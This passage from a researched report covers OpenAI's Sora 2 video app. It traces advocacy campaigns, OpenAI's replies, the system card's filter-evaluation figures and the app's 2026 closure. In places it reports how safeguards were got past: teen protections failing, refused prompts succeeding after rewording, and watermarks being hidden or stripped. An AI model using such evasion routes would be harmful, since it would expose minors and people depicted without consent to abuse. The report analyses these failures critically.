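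The accounts listed the ages of young teenagers, so OpenAI can't blame these results on children who lied about being adults. Its safeguards for teenagers should have been active, and they failed at least 22 times.

How often the safeguards held is less clear. flyingpenguin's *OpenAI Sora 2*, a fiercely hostile blog post about Ekō's full report, reports that 61% of harmful requests succeeded. That would fit 22 videos from 36 attempts, but the post doesn't give the number of attempts, so 36 is only inferred from the percentage. In any case, researchers who set out to obtain harmful videos will get more of them than ordinary teenagers do.

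The feed is more serious in one respect, because teenagers didn't have to ask for harmful content to see it. Ekō said its accounts were shown antisemitic caricatures, racist memes and simulated sexual violence. It said in its press release that harmful recommendations appeared "within minutes" of signing up, while flyingpenguin says antisemitic and school-shooting material appeared within three hours. Both could be true of different clips, but a parent would want to know which ones appeared within minutes. Four accounts are too few to estimate what a typical teenager saw.

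Ekō's campaigns director, Vicky Wyatt, called on regulators to act. The attorneys general of California and Delaware had just approved OpenAI's restructuring on conditions that included a safety committee with the power to pause unsafe releases. That committee could have done what Ekō wanted. OpenAI is not known to have replied publicly to Ekō's findings.

### The Disney licence

A month after Branch's letter, OpenAI was giving people new reasons to use Sora rather than withdrawing it. On 11 December, OpenAI and Disney announced that Sora users would be able to make videos with more than 200 Disney, Marvel, Pixar and Star Wars characters, and that some of these videos would stream on Disney+.

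Disney's studio belongs to the Motion Picture Association, which in October had accused OpenAI of letting infringement spread. That accusation is consistent with Disney licensing its characters to OpenAI, because Disney had objected to people using them without permission. Once Disney controlled that permission, it had something to license. Altman's concession on characters thus helped make a larger Sora possible, the opposite of what Public Citizen wanted.

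In Public Citizen's *Disney’s Deal With OpenAI Represents a Dangerous Mainstreaming of an Unregulated Technology*, Branch predicted that Disney characters would soon be swearing, using hateful speech or acting out fetish scenarios. The prediction was fair given what users had done with SpongeBob. He also warned that studios would use AI to replace writers, actors and technicians, an argument he had not made in his November letter.

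The children's advocacy group Fairplay objected on the same day. In *Disney betrays kids with OpenAI deal, child advocacy group says* (2025), Fairplay's director, Josh Golin, said OpenAI claimed to prohibit children from using Sora while luring them to it with their favourite characters. He overstated the prohibition, because OpenAI's terms allowed anyone aged 13 or over to use the app with a parent's permission. But *Frozen* and *Toy Story* have many fans under 13, and Disney's consent did nothing to make the app safer for them.

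### Did OpenAI yield only to the powerful?

Branch's complaint that OpenAI listened mainly to the famous fits the results fairly well.

| Who | Date in 2025 | What they wanted | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motion Picture Association | 6 October | OpenAI to take responsibility for preventing infringement | Tighter character filters, which Altman had already promised; no admission of responsibility |
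| King estate | 16 October | An end to disrespectful videos of King | A pause, and an opt-out for other estates |
| Cranston, SAG-AFTRA and agencies | 20 October | No copies of performers without consent | Regret, and a promise of better enforcement |
| Common Sense Media | 23 October | Teenagers to stay off Sora | No known concession |
| CODA | 27 October | No training without permission; sincere replies to complaints | Character filters and talks; no reported promise on training |
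| Public Citizen | Letter dated 10 November, reported on 11 November | Withdrawal of the model | The Disney licence a month later |
| Ekō | 21 November | Action by regulators | No known reply from OpenAI |

Fame alone did not win concessions from OpenAI. Robin Williams's daughter Zelda begged people to stop sending her videos of her father, and Malcolm X's daughter Ilyasah Shabazz asked why developers did not show the care they would want for their own families. Neither woman obtained a joint statement like the King estate's, but both appealed to the public, and neither is known to have made a formal request to OpenAI. The people who won specific concessions had a legal claim or an organisation behind them, and they complained to the company about a particular problem.

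They also asked for things that were easy for OpenAI to give. OpenAI could stop videos of King and lose almost nothing, but withdrawing Sora 2 would have meant losing the whole product. The Japanese case is the best evidence that this mattered. CODA represented some of the most valuable entertainment companies in the world, and they got filters, which were easy to grant, but no reported promise on training, which would have been hard to grant. So power did not guarantee success, at least when the request was a hard one.

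No group without power made a small request of OpenAI. Common Sense Media came close by listing missing parental controls, which OpenAI could have treated as a list of repairs, but its announcement advised parents and didn't ask OpenAI for anything. Ekō appealed to regulators, and Public Citizen made the largest demand of all. The campaigns therefore don't show whether OpenAI ignored these groups because they were weak or because they hadn't asked for anything it was willing to give.

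Ordinary users, not just the powerful, obtained protections. They got optional limits on cameos, and the stronger guardrails in the Cranston settlement also covered individuals in general, at least as the signatories worded it.

But Branch was right that people shown in the videos had to protect themselves. A woman depicted in a fetish video wanted something as narrow as Cranston did, but she had to find the setting and delete the clips herself. OpenAI made each of its concessions after releasing the app, when the videos were already circulating.

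### The lawsuit of November 2026

Public Citizen cited no law in its letter about Sora. A year later, on 12 November 2026, it joined the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI in suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXSI under California's unfair competition law. The groups want a judge to stop all five companies from developing or deploying new AI models, according to *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026). Swenson's account of the case covers cyberattacks and the loss of human control over AI but does not mention Sora.

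## How did OpenAI respond, and why did it close Sora?

OpenAI is not known to have replied directly to Public Citizen's letter, but it defended Sora to reporters. It kept adding features to the app for another four months before closing it.

### What OpenAI told its critics

OpenAI did not immediately comment when the Associated Press asked about the letter on 11 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's version of the story, *Watchdog Group Public Citizen Demands OpenAI Withdraw AI Video App Sora*. In a statement to CyberScoop, however, a spokesperson said that OpenAI had "multiple guardrails intended to ensure" that Sora could not depict living people unless they had uploaded a cameo and agreed to its use. The spokesperson called cameos "fully opt-in" and cited the identity check, watermark, metadata and tracing tools.

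Most of the statement described how OpenAI had designed the safeguards, while Branch was complaining about how they worked in practice. Saying that the feature was opt-in did not answer his harassment charge, which concerned women who had opted in. The spokesperson also referred CyberScoop to the system card, where OpenAI concedes that classifiers, the programs that sort permitted content from prohibited content, cannot easily detect some deceptive videos because so much depends on context. That reply to the charge about false news was honest but not reassuring. The statement, as CyberScoop reported it, did not address the demand to take Sora offline.

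A month later OpenAI answered a different complaint, about fake videos of US immigration raids. The Business & Human Rights Centre, which invites companies to respond to allegations against them, had asked about allegations that people were using Sora to mislead the public and profit from "dehumanizing" scenes, and that the watermark was "incredibly easy" to hide. In the reply quoted in the Centre's *OpenAI responds to concerns about Sora's alleged generation of dehumanising ICE raid* (2025), OpenAI said that deceptive videos came from many tools and required "an ecosystem-wide effort". OpenAI had a point, since The Washington Post had found that all eight platforms it tested stripped out Sora's metadata. But its reply about the watermark was that Sora videos had one, which did not address the complaint that people could hide it.

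### The case for gradual release

OpenAI had made its fullest defence in the system card, before Branch wrote. It argued there for what it called iterative deployment, which meant releasing the model with tight limits, seeing how people used it, and adjusting the rules. The company required invitations at launch, barred users from uploading videos, restricted uploads of photographs showing realistic people, and set stricter limits on content involving minors.

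Branch wanted guarantees before the release. Releasing first, as OpenAI did, can reveal misuse that testers miss, since testers who are looking for nudity may never think of giantess videos. But the early mistakes harm strangers. The approach also requires a gradual release, and Sora had a million downloads in under five days. OpenAI had delayed a video model for safety before. CyberScoop reported that the company held back the first Sora until after the 2024 US elections because of concerns about disinformation.

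OpenAI's other argument was that several safeguards are better than one. Software first checks the prompt. If Sora makes the video, a second set of checks, including a separate AI model that OpenAI trained to reason about its content rules, examines the result. Stricter filters decide what reaches the feed, and user reports and human reviewers deal with some of what gets through. If the first check missed one bad request in ten and the second missed one in twenty, only one in 200 would get past both, provided the two checks failed independently. They may not, because a request worded innocently enough to pass the first check may produce a video that looks innocent enough to pass the second.

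OpenAI tested the checks on finished videos with thousands of adversarial prompts from its testers. It ran the prompts through a version of Sora 2 built to comply with any request, then measured how the checks handled the output. The "not_unsafe" score is the share of unsafe output that the checks blocked, and "not_overrefuse" is the share of harmless output that they let through. OpenAI needed both because a filter that blocked everything would score 100% on the first and zero on the second.

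The first two columns of figures are OpenAI's, and the last follows from them by subtraction.

| Category | Unsafe output blocked | Harmless output let through | Unsafe outputs missed per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content, no real person's likeness | 96.04% | 96.20% | 396 |
| Sexual content using a likeness | 98.40% | 97.60% | 160 |
| Self-harm | 99.70% | 94.60% | 30 |
| Violence and gore | 95.10% | 97.00% | 490 |
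| Prohibited political persuasion | 95.52% | 98.67% | 448 |
| Extremism and hate | 96.82% | 99.11% | 318 |

If users produced 10,000 unsafe sexual videos of real people comparable to those in the test, about 160 would get through. For violence, the number would be about 490. The self-harm filter missed the least and blocked the largest share of harmless material, 5.4%.

These are not the rates at which people on Sora met harmful videos. The test measured what happened to an unsafe video once the model had made it, and a real-world rate also depends on how often people ask for such things. Imagine that one request in 1,000 would produce prohibited violence. Out of a million requests, 1,000 would be violent and 49 of those would get through. The same filter would block 3% of the 999,000 harmless ones, or about 30,000. Nearly everyone who met a refusal would have done nothing wrong, which may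 help explain why users were complaining about violation errors within days of launch. (The true number of wrongly blocked videos was probably lower, because harmless examples in a test like this tend to be borderline.)

People also retry refused requests. If each attempt at a violent video had an independent 4.9% chance of success, someone who tried ten times would have about a 40% chance of succeeding at least once. Attempts are not really independent, but persistence clearly helped in NewsGuard's test, where rewording a refused request often worked.

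OpenAI's results look much better than those of the Anti-Defamation League, which found that Sora 2 refused only 30 of 50 hateful or extremist prompts. Some of the gap is probably due to different definitions, since the League chose prompts that it considered hateful and OpenAI graded videos against its own rules. OpenAI had also used its testers' findings to tune the filters, so its tests may have used the kinds of trick the filters were best at catching. On the other hand, OpenAI's figures appear to leave out the check on prompts, which would have stopped some requests earlier.

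The choice of categories matters more for Branch's complaints. A video counted as unsafe only if it broke one of OpenAI's rules. If the graders saw nothing prohibited in a fetish video of a clothed woman, they would have counted it as harmless, and letting it through would have raised OpenAI's second score. The results have no row for impersonation, copyright or false news, so even 100% in every row would have left most of the letter unanswered.

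### New features after the letter

The Disney licence in December was the most public sign that OpenAI meant to keep Sora going. According to TechInformed, OpenAI was still adding features the next year, with longer clips and higher resolution for developers on 12 March 2026 and a video editor in the app and on the website on 19 March.

A change to the rules on photographs concerned the main point of Branch's complaint. In *Creating with Sora safely*, dated 23 March, OpenAI said it was letting people make videos from photographs of family and friends. Users first had to attest that they had the right to use the photograph and that everyone shown had consented.

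The post gives no date for the feature's launch. In January 2026, apiyis.pages.dev, a vendor's site for developers, still described a ban on uploading faces. AI Engineering's *Sora Now Allows Real‑Person Photo Uploads for Video Generation*, an undated blog post, reported that uploads had begun that week, after ByteDance released its rival model Seedance 2.0. Neither source is strong, but they suggest that the feature arrived between January and 23 March.

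To make a cameo, a person had to record their own face and voice. With a photograph, someone else ticked a box on their behalf, and that could be a vindictive former partner. OpenAI said that it applied stricter limits to videos made from photographs than to cameos, with the strictest for images of children, and that these videos would always have a watermark when shared. The limits seem to have been real, as AI Engineering found that only a small fraction of uploads got through. But OpenAI had told CyberScoop in November that its guardrails were meant to keep living people out of Sora unless they had uploaded a cameo, and by March that was no longer the rule.

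OpenAI had also become less definite about watermarks. It said in its launch post that all outputs carried a visible watermark, but in March it said that "many" did.

### The closure

OpenAI announced the end of Sora on 24 March 2026, the day after it published the safety post. It closed the app and website on 26 April and set 24 September as the end date for the developer API, according to OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*. The API seems to have closed on schedule. By 13 October, the Chinese technology outlet 智东西 had described the model as out of service in *OpenAI弃子变棋子，Sora借初创公司复活* (2026).

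Engadget's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app* quoted an OpenAI spokesperson as saying that "as we focus and compute demand grows," the Sora researchers would continue to work on simulating the physical world, to help develop robots. Compute is the processing power that AI companies need to train and run models. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* reported that all the leading companies were short of it, and that OpenAI was prioritizing business products as competition from Anthropic and Google grew. Altman told employees that closing Sora would free resources for the next generation of models, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI Discontinuing Sora AI Video App*.

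The Wall Street Journal then reported that Sora was losing "roughly a million dollars a day", as quoted by Kotaku. The figure came from one unnamed person familiar with the matter. No Film School's *OpenAI’s Sora Was Reportedly Losing Around $1 Million Per Day* identifies the Journal article as "The Sudden Fall of OpenAI's Most Hyped Product Since ChatGPT". Daily use had peaked at about a million people and fallen below 500,000, which does not conflict with Bloomberg's count of 4.7 million monthly users.

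A free video app could easily lose this much. *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*, in the newsletter The Batch, reported that free users could make about five ten-second clips a day and that most of Sora's revenue came from people who paid for ChatGPT. At the ten cents a second that Microsoft charged developers, five clips would have sold for $5. OpenAI's own costs were presumably lower, but a loss of $1 million a day across 500,000 daily users is $2 each per day, or about $60 a month, while the cheaper of the two subscriptions that included Sora cost $20 a month. This estimate is rough, because the reported loss may include spending unrelated to the app's users.

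The Decoder's *OpenAI's Sora burned a million dollars a day*, summarising the Journal, also cited copyright trouble and a worry inside OpenAI that low-quality videos would damage its brand, but gave pressure from Anthropic as the decisive reason. Industry sources told The Verge that Sora had fallen behind competing video models, and OpenAI also abandoned plans to put video generation into ChatGPT (Field, 2026, *Why OpenAI killed Sora*). Disney, which had agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI, reportedly had only hours' notice of the closure. A source told Axios that no money changed hands.

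OpenAI's explanation and the Journal's are broadly consistent. The company wanted to use its chips for something else, and Sora was an obvious product to take them from because it was losing money and users.

### Did the campaigners contribute?

There is no good evidence that Public Citizen or any other critic directly caused the closure. AP (2026) described the outcry over deepfakes in its story on the shutdown but did not call it the cause. OpenAI's silence about its critics is weak evidence, since a company has little reason to credit them. Its conduct is better evidence that they were not the direct cause. OpenAI was adding features to Sora five days before it announced the closure, and it left the API open for six months afterwards. The Post had found in 2025 that videos made through the API carried neither the watermark nor the metadata. A company closing Sora because of deepfakes would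 probably have shut the API first.

It is also unclear whether the congressional oversight committees or the Federal Trade Commission acted on their copies of the letter. A month later, Branch testified before the House Financial Services Committee, which was not one of the recipients. In written testimony, Branch (2025) asked whether AI would serve the public or "a narrow set of powerful corporate actors". California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November 2026, long after Sora had closed. The summary in AP's *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) describes accusations of deceptive safety claims and dangerous models, and does not mention Sora.

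It is more plausible that critics influenced the closure indirectly. MacRumors wrote that OpenAI's guardrails "killed some of the interest in the app". On this account, critics forced OpenAI to restrict Sora, the restrictions made it less fun, people left, and a product with few users was easy to cut. Some evidence supports the first step, since OpenAI tightened its rules after complaints from King's estate and Cranston. The Journal reported the last step. The claim that the restrictions drove users away is the weakest, because MacRumors gave no figures for it.

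Downloads had fallen 45% by January, according to Axios. The restrictions may have driven people away, but users may also have grown bored of the videos or switched to better rival models. Separating these explanations would require daily usage figures from before and after each restriction, and even those would be hard to interpret because OpenAI was opening the app to new countries and Android phones at about the same time. Losing users also had a benefit for OpenAI, since each free user cost it money.

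Even if the indirect account is right, the credit would belong mostly to the studios, estates and actors who complained first, because the main restrictions date from October 2025 and Branch's letter from November. Rights holders have the strongest claim, since the Journal reported copyright trouble among the problems. Critics may also have added to the worry about OpenAI's brand, but The Decoder described that worry as being about low-quality videos, which is different from concern for the women in fetish videos.

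At least one prominent critic, Sam Gregory, did not see Sora's closure as a victory. Gregory runs Witness, a nonprofit that works against deceptive AI and deepfakes. He told The Verge that he was not sorry to lose a tool for making "AI slop", but was angry that things seemed to change only for business reasons and not because of real harm. He said that in six months OpenAI had "normalized" a world in which people are unsure what they are seeing, whether comedy or footage of a war, and that the consequences "will reverberate even if the app is gone."

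If Gregory is right about the motive, OpenAI would have no objection to Sora's return once somebody else could make it profitable. In October 2026 The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* reported talks about such a return. According to 智东西's account of the report, OpenAI was negotiating with a startup founded by the Hollywood executive Jeffrey Katzenberg, the former Sora head Bill Peebles and the former Dropbox finance chief Sujay Jaswa. The startup would adapt Sora and sell it to filmmakers, and OpenAI would receive a stake. They had not settled whether the startup would get the model's weights, the learned numbers it would need to run or alter Sora independently. A tool for professionals would presumably not include the feed and the cameos, and so would avoid much of the harassment. Still, the talks are hard to explain if OpenAI closed Sora because it thought the model was too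 dangerous to sell.
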